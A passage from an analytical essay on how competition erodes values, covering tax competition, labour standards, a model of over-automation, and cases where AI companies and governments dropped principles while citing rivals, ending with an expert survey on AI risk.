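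These are selected replies from a panel that the Chamber chose, so they are not a survey of the profession. But they fit the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller's view that companies have more freedom to cooperate than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller describes several existing options with different degrees of legal protection. Altman may therefore be right about much safety work. Two companies can test each other's models for dangerous behaviour and still compete as hard as before for customers.

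Amodei has a stronger case about an agreed limit on progress, because this directly restricts how rivals improve their products. Legal uncertainty can also discourage cooperation that a court would probably allow. Felstead (2025) makes this argument about joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Justice Department and FTC could reduce the uncertainty when they update their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

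A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge them. Even a favorable letter would not stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers have done. Congress could offer more protection. In 1984, when American companies were worried about Japanese competition, it passed a law that protects registered joint research projects from triple damages. But that law encouraged rivals to do more research together, while the AI companies would be agreeing to do some of their research more slowly.

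A waiver from the US government would also not protect the companies in other countries. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that they have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

The simplest legal solution is for governments to set the limits themselves, so that the companies are obeying a law instead of making a pact. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this because the major developers had shown that they would not put safety first on their own. But President Trump rejected calls for regulation within days of Amodei's essay. A badly designed law could also reduce competition, as the GDPR seems to have done among apps.

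## Equality: tax competition, labour standards and automation

Governments that want to keep companies can spare them from antitrust action, tax them less or require less of them as employers. Economists call this *regulatory competition*, which means setting taxes or rules to attract or keep business that could go elsewhere. It matters for relative equality, another of Dafoe's examples, because taxes on profits help pay for schools and pensions, and a company can usually move its profits more easily than a nurse can move her job. Competition between companies may add to the problem if it leads them to replace workers with AI faster than is good even for their own shareholders.

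### Two countries after the same profits

Suppose two countries of equal size both tax company profits at 28%. Companies earn 100 in each country, so each government collects 28. If one country then sets a lower rate than the other, profits of 5 move to it for every percentage point of difference.

The first country cuts its rate to 24%. Profits of 20 move in, and it collects 24% of 120, or 28.8. The second country keeps profits of only 80 and collects 22.4. Its best reply is to cut to 22%, which raises its revenue to 24.2, and then the first country cuts again. The cuts stop when both charge 20%, because a country that then cut to 19% would collect slightly less. Each country again has profits of 100, but collects 20 instead of 28.

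A small country has more to gain from undercutting. If companies there earn only 10, halving the rate from 28% to 14% costs the government 1.4. If the cut attracts profits of 20 from abroad, those bring in 2.8.

This depends on how easily profits move. If only 2 moved for each percentage point, neither of the equal countries would gain by cutting its rate. In *Testing the Tax Competition Theory*, Riedl and Rocha-Akis (2009) found that, across 17 rich countries, a country's taxable profits shrink when it raises its own rate and grow when its neighbours raise theirs.

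A government that loses 8 in revenue has to spend less or tax something that can't move away as easily, such as wages or shopping. Either usually widens the gap between rich and poor, since richer people own most company shares. Lower taxes could make up for this if they brought enough growth, but economists disagree about whether they do. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The corporate tax rate really matters* (2026) links more competitive corporate taxes to faster growth. Social Europe's *Corporate tax cuts do not boost growth* summarises a review of many earlier studies in which, on a simple average, a cut of ten percentage points went with 0.2 points of extra growth a year. But the studies that found the largest effects tended to be the least precise, and the reviewers doubt that the cuts raised growth at all.

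### Why rates fell but revenue didn't

Average corporate tax rates in rich countries fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to less than 35% by 2001, according to *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2002). In 1992 a European Union committee recommended a minimum of 30%. The only lower rate in Europe at the time was Ireland's special rate for manufacturers. Ten years later, a third of EU members charged 30% or less.

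The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also hosts international tax talks, publishes figures for a much wider group. According to its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), the average corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2020, and was still 21.2% in 2026.

Devereux and colleagues studied 21 countries from 1983 to 1999 to check whether governments were reacting to each other's corporate tax rates or cutting their own for similar reasons. They found that governments did respond to each other, and those with high rates responded most. Governments competed mainly over the headline rate and the share of a company's total profit taken in tax. That share is what matters to a company choosing between two countries for a new factory.

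*Corporate tax competition* (Heimberger, 2021) combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and also found signs of competition, but the estimates varied a lot with the method, the country's size and its government's politics. *Tax competition as a cause of falling corporate income taxes* (Hochgatterer and Leibrecht, 2010) discusses other explanations, such as the political climate and voters who compare their government with its neighbours. Devereux and colleagues doubt that voters had much influence, because corporate tax is complicated and few people think about it when they vote.

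Governments can also compete without changing the headline tax rate, for example by letting companies deduct more of what they spend on research. Ducept, Godar and Parrinello (2025), in *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition*, counted 295 corporate tax reforms in the EU between 2014 and 2022, of which 254 changed what counts as taxable profit. The share of profits that multinationals paid in tax fell from 20.8% to 18.1%, and reforms explain a little over half of this fall. A country was 15% more likely to cut its rate for each percentage point that the rate was above the average in the rest of the EU. Governments of the left and right made fairly similar reforms.

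Yet corporate tax revenue rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to OECD figures reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue*. In low-income countries, corporate tax revenue grew from 0.8% of the economy to 3.1%.

Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, explain how revenue held up worldwide.

| World figures | Earlier | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits as a share of income | 14% (1975) | 20% |
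| Share of profits paid in corporate tax | 27% (1967) | 20% |
| Share of multinationals' foreign profits shifted to tax havens | 4% (1975) | 34% |
| Corporate tax lost this way, as a share of what governments collect | under 1% (1975) | about 8% |

The tax rate on profits fell from 27% to 20%. Governments still collected about as much as before, 4% of income compared with 3.8%, but only because profits grew from 14% to 20% of income. The revenue figures understate the harm to equality, because the tax rate fell on the income that grew fastest.

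### Moving profits without moving the factory

Many profits move only on paper. A company can transfer ownership of its logo to a subsidiary in Bermuda and have its German subsidiary pay to use it. The payments shift profit from Germany to Bermuda without changing the work anyone does in either country.

To estimate how much profit companies shift to tax havens, Gidron and colleagues compare companies' profits with the wages they pay. In Ireland, local companies earned about 50 cents of profit for each euro of wages in 2015. Foreign companies earned about €8, and still earned €6.67 in 2023. Gidron and colleagues treat the excess as profit shifted from other countries, and estimate that companies shifted $1,038 billion to havens in 2023. Their estimates for years before 2015 are rougher, because they assume that American companies always accounted for the same share of the shifted profit.

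The share of foreign profits going to havens has fallen slightly since 2015, when it was 36%. American companies account for the decline. They shifted more than half their foreign profits in 2018 but 41% in 2023, after the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and tightened its rules. The share for other countries' companies rose from 27% to 31%. A country can keep more profits at home partly by taxing them less, but its treasury then gains less than the fall in shifting suggests.

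Workers can also lose directly. Some French companies share part of their profits with their staff, so moving profits to a tax haven leaves less to share. Chiocchetti, François and colleagues found in *Shift or Share?* that profit shifting by French multinationals reduced these payments.

### Labour and environmental standards

Governments might compete for companies by weakening labour standards as well as by cutting taxes. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that weaker standards in other countries led to weaker standards at home. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law. A government can keep its law on working hours but hire fewer inspectors, which attracts less attention than repealing the law.

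Other standards have risen as trade has grown. The political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect* in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set strict limits on car exhaust, and its market was too large for carmakers to ignore. Once a company has designed a cleaner car for California, selling it everywhere may be cheaper than making two versions. The company may also want other places to adopt California's rule, so that its rivals face the same costs.

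The effect seems to cross borders. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* finds that developing countries that export cars and parts tend to have stricter emission limits if they sell to countries with stricter limits. But the effect may not extend far beyond rules on products. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at the total amount American states made businesses spend on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states.

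Whether competition weakens a rule may depend on whether companies can avoid the rule by moving. A carmaker can't escape California's exhaust limits by building its cars in Nevada, because the limits apply to cars sold in California. But a clothing company can escape strict factory inspections by moving abroad and still sell its shirts in the country it left, where shoppers can't tell from a shirt how safe the factory was. Corporate tax is more like the factory inspections, since a company can book its profits in Bermuda and keep selling in Germany.

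Importers can still put pressure on factories if they ask about conditions there. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash found that a country's labour rights depended less on how much it traded than on whom it traded with. Countries tended to protect workers better when the countries they exported to protected workers well.

*Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an introduction to a set of essays on Vogel's ideas, reports that virtually all scholars who had examined the race-to-the-bottom theory challenged it. Davies and Vadlamannati's later results show that this rejection is too sweeping for labour standards, but the scholars' doubts are still a good reason not to assume that every rule a company dislikes will disappear.

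### Welfare in open economies

Countries that trade more tend to have larger governments, although competition might be expected to force them to cut spending. Dani Rodrik found this pattern across more than 100 countries in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998). He suggested that people who depend on foreign markets want more protection against downturns in those markets. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued the same year that small countries largely explain the pattern, because they trade a lot and also spend more on government relative to their size.

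Welfare spending can also help a country compete, for instance if it keeps workers healthy or makes them more willing to change jobs. Competition doesn't pressure countries to cut spending that helps them in this way. *Globalisation and the Future of the Welfare State* concludes that a strong welfare state does not necessarily make a country less competitive.

Some governments have nevertheless cut benefits in the name of competitiveness. *The economisation of social policy and the rise of a crisis-prone culture* (Kananen, 2024) describes how Denmark and Finland have made benefits harder to get since the 1990s. From 2018, unemployed people in Finland had to do at least five days of paid work or approved activities in every 65 days or face a penalty, even if neither was available. Kananen mostly blames an economic doctrine that officials had adopted. Officials also hoped to get more people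 into work, so foreign competition was probably only part of the reason. But a government that believes it must cut benefits to compete will do so even if it is mistaken.

### A 15% floor under corporate tax

In October 2021, nearly 140 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, wherever they book them. The rules, known as Pillar Two, cover companies with revenues above €750 million. They work a little like California's exhaust limits, because a company can't avoid them just by moving its profits.

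Suppose a German company books profits of 100 in a haven that charges 5%. Germany can collect another 10 to bring the tax up to the 15% minimum. If Germany chooses not to, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. The company pays 15 either way, so the haven's low rate no longer saves it anything. The haven would do better to introduce its own top-up tax and collect the 10 before Germany does.

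The 15% minimum is too low to prevent all competition over rates. The two countries in the earlier example stopped cutting at 20%, so it would not affect them, whereas a 25% minimum would leave each with revenue of 25 instead of 20. The OECD's average rate of 21.2% is also well above the minimum.

In June 2025 the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits booked elsewhere. Congress had been considering a tax on companies and investors from countries that charged these top-ups, and dropped it after the deal. The official reason for the exemption, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The accounting network RSM reports that 147 countries and territories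 had accepted the new rules by 5 January 2026, and that only the United States then qualified for the exemption.

The exemption does not cover a country's own top-up tax, as Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* explains. Ireland can still charge an American company 15% on its Irish profits. But if a haven charges the company 5% and has no top-up tax, Germany can no longer collect the missing 10%, though the United States may tax some of it under its own rules. Havens therefore regain some of their incentive to undercut other countries, and American companies did about half of all profit shifting in 2015. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the compromise to losing the minimum tax altogether.

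So far several low-tax countries have chosen to collect the top-up tax themselves. Ireland expects it to bring in €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Companies are paying more tax, but much of it is going to the places that used to undercut other countries rather than to the countries where the profits came from.

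Regfollower (2024) reports that the OECD thinks the prospect of a minimum tax may have helped stop the fall in rates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average rate had already levelled off by 2020, the year before the agreement.

Countries are also shifting to forms of tax competition that the rules still allow. A company with enough staff and buildings in a country can pay less than 15% there, and the rules treat some tax credits more like grants than tax cuts. In 2023, Bermuda, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland were considering such credits, according to a report that Ducept and colleagues cite. Gaul and Schulz found in *The effect of global anti-tax avoidance efforts on sub-national profit shifting* that tighter international rules led companies to expand in low-tax areas within countries.

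### Why rivals may automate too much

Taxes and benefits redistribute income after people have earned it. AI may change the share of income that goes to workers in the first place. If it does, competition would be only part of the cause, because a company without rivals would also like to save on wages.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to isolate the effect of competition. Suppose a group of competing companies employs workers who each cost £100 a day, and an AI system can do the same job for £30. Replacing a worker then saves £70 a day. On average, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and they used to spend half their pay on these companies' products. Each job lost therefore reduces the companies' total sales by £35 a day.

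With seven equal companies, the one that cuts the job loses only £5 of those sales. Its rivals lose the other £30, which is an externality between companies. The extra cost of fitting AI to a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to £100 for the hardest. Each company keeps automating jobs until that cost reaches £65, when it has replaced 65% of its workers. If the seven acted together, they would count the full £35 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

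In general, if s is the saving per job, ℓ the lost sales, N the number of companies and k the fitting cost for the hardest job, each company replaces a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its workers. Together they would earn the most if each replaced a share (s − ℓ)/k.

| Companies | Share of jobs replaced | Gain in profit, per original job | Workers' income, per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | £6.13 | £75.50 |
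| Two | 52.5% | £4.59 | £63.25 |
| Seven | 65% | £1.63 | £54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | £0 | £51.00 |

As the number of competing companies grows, workers lose more income and the companies keep less of the gain from automation. When there are very many companies, they end up no richer than before AI.

Competition to automate can even make companies poorer. Suppose there are two companies, AI costs £80 a day per job, and every job is equally easy to automate. Replacing a worker saves a company £20 a day but loses it £17.50 in sales, so each company replaces all its workers, whatever its rival does. Each also loses £17.50 for every worker its rival replaces, so both end up £15 a day worse off per job.

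Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test remedies. A universal basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change what a company gains by replacing the next worker. Retraining helps if it leads to better-paid work, because displaced workers then spend more. If they ended up earning more than before, companies would automate too little. The only remedy that fully works in the model is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is £30 with seven companies.

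They argue that a voluntary pact would fail because each company gains by automating, no matter what the others do. But the companies they describe choose only once. As with the messaging companies, a pact might last longer if companies chose repeatedly and could see each other's decisions, though competition law might forbid it.

The model probably exaggerates the harm in other ways. When displaced workers spend less, prices fall, and the main version counts this as a loss to companies but not as a gain to customers who still have their incomes. It also assumes that workers spend half their income in their own industry. A bank's former staff spend most of their income outside banking, so even a bank with no rivals would ignore most of the sales that its layoffs destroy. In that case the externality remains, but competition between banks causes less of it.

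Cheaper AI and competition have separate effects in the example. If the cost of AI fell from £30 to nothing, seven competing companies would replace 95% of their workers instead of 65%, and a single company would replace 65% instead of 35%. Cheaper AI raises the share of workers replaced by 30 percentage points with or without competition, and competition adds another 30 at either price.

### Jobs and wages so far

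Companies have begun to cite AI when they cut jobs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a report that AI was a main reason in more than half the cases. These explanations come largely from the companies themselves, and managers may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales or excessive hiring.

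Studies of employment records have had more mixed results. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors reported from American payroll data that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while pay had changed little. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 Danish occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Both studies cover a period before companies had today's AI agents, so neither is a good guide to how many jobs those agents will replace.

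Labour's share of income was under pressure well before generative AI. The long rise in profits came partly from owners taking a larger share of what companies produce and partly from companies doing more of the world's business. Gidron and colleagues' figures end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can explain very little of the rise.

None of these figures separates the effect of competition from that of technology. A better test would compare industries where AI can do similar work but companies face different numbers of rivals. If the model is right, companies with many close rivals should cut more jobs than those with few, even when the AI costs the same.

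If AI moves a large share of income from wages to profits, tax competition will matter more. Governments that now rely on taxing workers would have to raise more from companies, which can move their profits abroad. Competition would also make it difficult to tax automation, because the tax would raise domestic companies' costs and they could lose business to rivals in countries without it.

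## Principles that AI companies and governments have dropped while racing

A government that decides not to tax automation can say that foreign competition left it no choice. It may be right, or it may never have wanted the tax. The same doubt arises whenever an AI company or a government drops a principle and mentions its rivals. Four questions help in judging such a case:

1. Did the company or government hold the value before? Nobody can sacrifice a principle they never followed.
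2. Did keeping it cost performance?
3. Did they cite their rivals?
4. Would the change have come anyway?

The third question is the easiest to answer but the least informative, because a company can blame China without being under any pressure, or may not mention the pressure it is under. The fourth is the most important but the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun events without the rivals. The same questions apply to safety commitments, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but the cases here mostly concern other values.

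### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its first AI principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, which Fortune (2025) describes as a Pentagon project on using AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Google promised not to work on weapons, or on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). It also gave up business by not renewing its Maven contract (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use*, 2025).

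On 4 February 2025 Google removed both promises. Google's *Responsible AI*, the statement announcing the new principles, does not mention them. It cites "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and says that democracies should lead. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the statement, had warned in 2017 of a harmful race to the finish. The statement also gives reasons unrelated to rivals, namely that AI had grown from a research niche into a technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own principles. A year later, Google (2026) said the change reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

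The pledge may not have been holding Google back in the AI race. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising rather than military contracts, and a contract to identify targets would have done little to help its chatbot catch up with ChatGPT. The pledge could have mattered more to the United States. If its armed forces needed Google's AI to keep up with China, then Google gave up its principle to help its government compete.

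Google might have dropped the pledge even without a race, because it would still have wanted the Pentagon's money. Its staff had stopped it from taking that money in 2018, but they had less power by 2025. In 2024, Google had dismissed dozens of employees who protested against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights. It says it will assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. A flat ban on weapons work applies whatever rivals do, but a company that weighs benefits against risks can count keeping up with a rival as a benefit, which makes competition more important in future decisions.

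### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic had avoided money from authoritarian governments and had turned down Saudi investment, according to The American Bazaar. An exception came in 2024, when a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though Anthropic had not asked for that investment.

On 20 July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the message with his earlier argument that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

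Amodei's reason for seeking Gulf investment was that he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", as quoted by Oladimeji (2025) in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. Staying on the frontier means keeping up with the best developers, so this was a concern about competition, though the quote names no rivals. He also wrote that he wished Anthropic weren't in this position.

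This is the clearest sacrifice among the four main cases here, because Amodei described the value, the disadvantage of keeping it and his regret at giving it up. He was writing to employees, some of whom had probably joined because of the company's principles, so he had a reason to make the decision sound forced. But he would have been unlikely to volunteer the word "dictators" if he had only wanted an excuse.

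He still wanted the investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that Gulf governments would profit from Anthropic without gaining influence over it.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, then helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. TechBriefly (2026) lists Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the other investors. An announcement from GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, shows that MGX invested again in May.

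It is harder to say whether Anthropic needed this money. Both rounds included many investors from outside the Gulf, and if they would have put in the Gulf funds' share on the same terms, Anthropic gave up its principle for very little. If Anthropic would have had to raise less or sell its shares at a lower price, Amodei was right about the cost of refusing. A developer without rivals could have accepted less money and built more slowly, so competition probably led Anthropic to take the money, or at least to take it sooner.

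### Copyright and the race with China

American copyright law lets people copy some work without permission under a rule called *fair use*. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on millions of the newspaper's articles, and OpenAI replied that training is fair use.

In March 2025 OpenAI made this argument to the White House, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data regardless of the law, and that if American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to weigh in on court cases where important principles were at stake. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that includes OpenAI and several of its main rivals, also linked existing copyright law to American competitiveness.

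In a filing on 1 September 2026 in the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Justice Department argued that requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI*). Stanley Woodward, one of the lawyers who signed the filing, wrote that the administration would never let a mistaken view of copyright put the country "at a disadvantage relative to our foreign adversaries" (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*).

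OpenAI fails the first question because it had trained on copyrighted work without permission long before Lehane's letter. It was defending an existing practice rather than giving up a principle. The US government is a better candidate because it would be giving up, on authors' behalf, some of their control over their work.

But the government can only give up that control if authors had it in the first place, and the courts have not settled this. The judge had not yet ruled on fair use in November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the case. The Justice Department also made an ordinary legal argument, that training is "transformative" because it uses a work for a new purpose. Sag, a copyright scholar who has himself filed a brief supporting fair use in the case, writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the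 filing is mostly right. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, agrees that the training was probably lawful, but objects to ChatGPT fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. The government could therefore have taken the same position even if China had no AI industry.

The cost of respecting copyright depends on the price of a licence, which Lehane did not estimate. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. At $10 each, licences would cost $108 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Anthropic agreed to pay roughly $3,000 per book in a 2025 settlement over pirated copies. At that price, the licences would cost $32.4 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its February round. OpenAI would also need licences from many authors and publishers outside this lawsuit.

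A licensing rule would apply to all American developers, so it need not put any of them behind another. The worry is that they would fall behind foreign rivals, which the EU has tried to address. Recital 106 of its AI Act, which helps explain the law's aims, says that a company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever it trained the model. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, writes that the EU drafted the recital to stop what the Justice Department now defends. Like California's exhaust limits, the rule would apply to both Chinese and American companies if they wanted local customers. However, a recital is not binding by itself, and this one does not cover models sold only outside the EU.

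### Climate targets

Lehane's letter also proposed special zones where AI companies could get permits for power plants faster. One option was a waiver from federal environmental review, "given the global competition for AI".

Microsoft and Google made climate promises before the AI boom. In 2020 Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and Google later set a target of net-zero emissions by the same year. But Microsoft's 2024 sustainability report put its emissions 29% above their 2020 level, largely because it was building data centres. Google reported that year that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, and attributed the rise mainly to electricity for data centres and to its suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2024 that the growth of AI had in many ways put the company's target five times as far away.

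Smith blamed growth rather than rivals, and even a monopolist with a popular AI service would need more data centres. Both companies had fallen behind on their 2030 targets, but neither had abandoned its target when it published these figures.

Competition matters more for the speed of construction. A company that can wait three years for a wind farm and a grid connection may be able to keep its climate promise, but one that fears falling behind may burn gas in the meantime. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre instead of waiting for enough power from the grid. xAI had made no comparable climate promise, but it showed its rivals how much time they could save. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, have signed long contracts for nuclear power. These contracts help them meet their climate targets and also compete, because both companies need all the electricity they can get.

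### Companies that kept a costly commitment

Seven months after the Gulf memo, however, Anthropic refused to give up what Amodei called "two narrow exceptions" to the US military's use of its models, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The Information reported that the dispute was over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which cut it off from military work. Anthropic said it would challenge the decision in court.

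The refusal was expensive, but Anthropic was still able to compete. In May it raised money again, and its finance chief spoke of "historic demand". Some customers and engineers may even have preferred a company that would stand up to the Pentagon, although it is hard to separate the effect of that preference from the effect of its models' quality.

One company's refusal may not protect privacy. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a rival without the exceptions, the surveillance may go ahead even though Anthropic has kept its principle.

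A Chinese developer made a comparable choice about safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored only 33%. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot could give up some hacking skill and stay competitive because most customers don't need it. Giving up a tenth of the model's ordinary programming ability would have been much harder.

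### The race as an argument

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. People who believe they are losing have less patience for public debate about how to use AI and more reason to distrust the other side. Their rivals may then feel threatened and speed up, so the talk can help start a real race.

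More recent critics think companies use the race to get what they want. Dozens of American newspapers called OpenAI's and Google's submissions to the White House "self-serving proposals", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The newspapers had their own interest in being paid for their articles. They also made a patriotic argument of their own, writing that respect for creators' property distinguishes the United States from communist China.

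Lehane's letter is good evidence for the critics. It cites competition with China as a reason for relief from state AI laws, a favourable approach to copyright, tax credits and loans for infrastructure, faster permits and more government spending on AI. Some of these might help the United States compete, but an AI company would want nearly all of them even if China had no AI industry, so competition with China explains very little about why the company wants them.

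The rivalry between the US and China is nevertheless real. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) notes that leading Chinese models tend to trail American ones by only months and cost much less to develop. Chinese rules require AI to "uphold core socialist values", and Chinese companies are exporting surveillance systems. If Chinese dominance would reduce privacy and freedom around the world, giving up some of either at home could preserve more of both overall. This is a serious argument for making sacrifices to win, and it doesn't depend on anyone's profits.

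Drexel wants the United States to compete hard, but he doubts that winning the technical race would protect American values. He thinks the two countries are too close for either to gain a lasting lead big enough to impose its values on the world. He also argues that American AI may already be weakening democracy at home, through deepfakes and political messages aimed at individual voters. In his view, a fixation on winning has left the United States without a clear idea of what democratic AI should be like.

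Even when a rival is real, a particular sacrifice may not help. China's progress may be a good reason to build power stations faster, but anyone who proposes skipping an environmental review still has to show that doing so would save enough time to matter.

### Telling a forced sacrifice from an excuse

These are my best readings of the four main cases, though the last column involves a good deal of guesswork.

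| What came under pressure | Held before? | Cost of keeping it | Rivals cited? | Change likely without the race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Yes | Military contracts | Yes, among other reasons | Quite possibly |
| Anthropic's avoidance of Gulf money | Mostly | Less capital, or dearer capital | Indirectly | Probably not so soon |
| Authors' control over AI training in the US | The courts have not decided | Depends on the price of licences | Yes | Quite possibly |
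| Microsoft's and Google's climate targets | Yes | Slower construction | No, they cited growth | Partly |

The most useful further evidence would be how each company responds to a rule that binds all its rivals too. The shop owners who reluctantly opened on Sundays would vote for a by-law closing every shop that day. Likewise, a company that reluctantly gave up a value should welcome a rule that lets it act on that value again without falling behind, while one that was making excuses would look for a new objection. Google could pass this test by supporting a ban on the kinds of weapons it once refused to build.

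OpenAI does badly when judged by whether it supports rules that also bind its rivals. The EU's copyright rule is meant to cover every company that sells models there, including Chinese ones, yet OpenAI's Lehane asked Washington to stop "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". He might reply that China would ignore the rule, and a company can reasonably oppose a law that only its rivals would break. A better test would be whether OpenAI would accept the same law with reliable inspections.

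Timing also helps show whether competition caused a change. OpenAI was already defending its use of copyrighted work in court a year before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model Lehane cited as a warning, so R1 can't be why OpenAI took that position. Private documents are usually better evidence than lobbying letters, especially if they discuss what the company would do without its rivals. A company that dropped a principle under pressure should also return to it when the pressure eases. If Anthropic could raise all the money it needed elsewhere and still sought more from the Gulf, Amodei's explanation would look much weaker.

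### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about.

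Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

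The estimate fell to 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that the higher risks may have fallen most partly because they started higher. That can't be the whole explanation, because the risk from the centralisation of power started even higher, at 18%, and fell only to 11%. The experts seem to have thought the race was easier to manage than the centralisation of power.

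These figures are weaker evidence about value erosion than they seem. The study defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes companies and countries more likely to release unsafe or unreliable systems, which is the narrow worry that Dafoe started from. It treated privacy, inequality and the centralisation of power as separate risks, and nobody asked how much competition contributed to them. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

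Their written comments are more informative about how the pressure works. One expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was likely, as carmakers and chemical companies had done before. Another pointed out that racing leads companies to lobby harder for deregulation, which would weaken rules that might have restrained them all. A third was more hopeful and suggested that developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company, but was less certain what could be done about rival countries.

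## How rivalry selects among kinds of state

Countries can lose something of value even if no government decides to give it up. If states that treat their people well keep losing to states that don't, good treatment becomes rarer, just as the shopping street ended up with fewer owners who wanted Sundays off.

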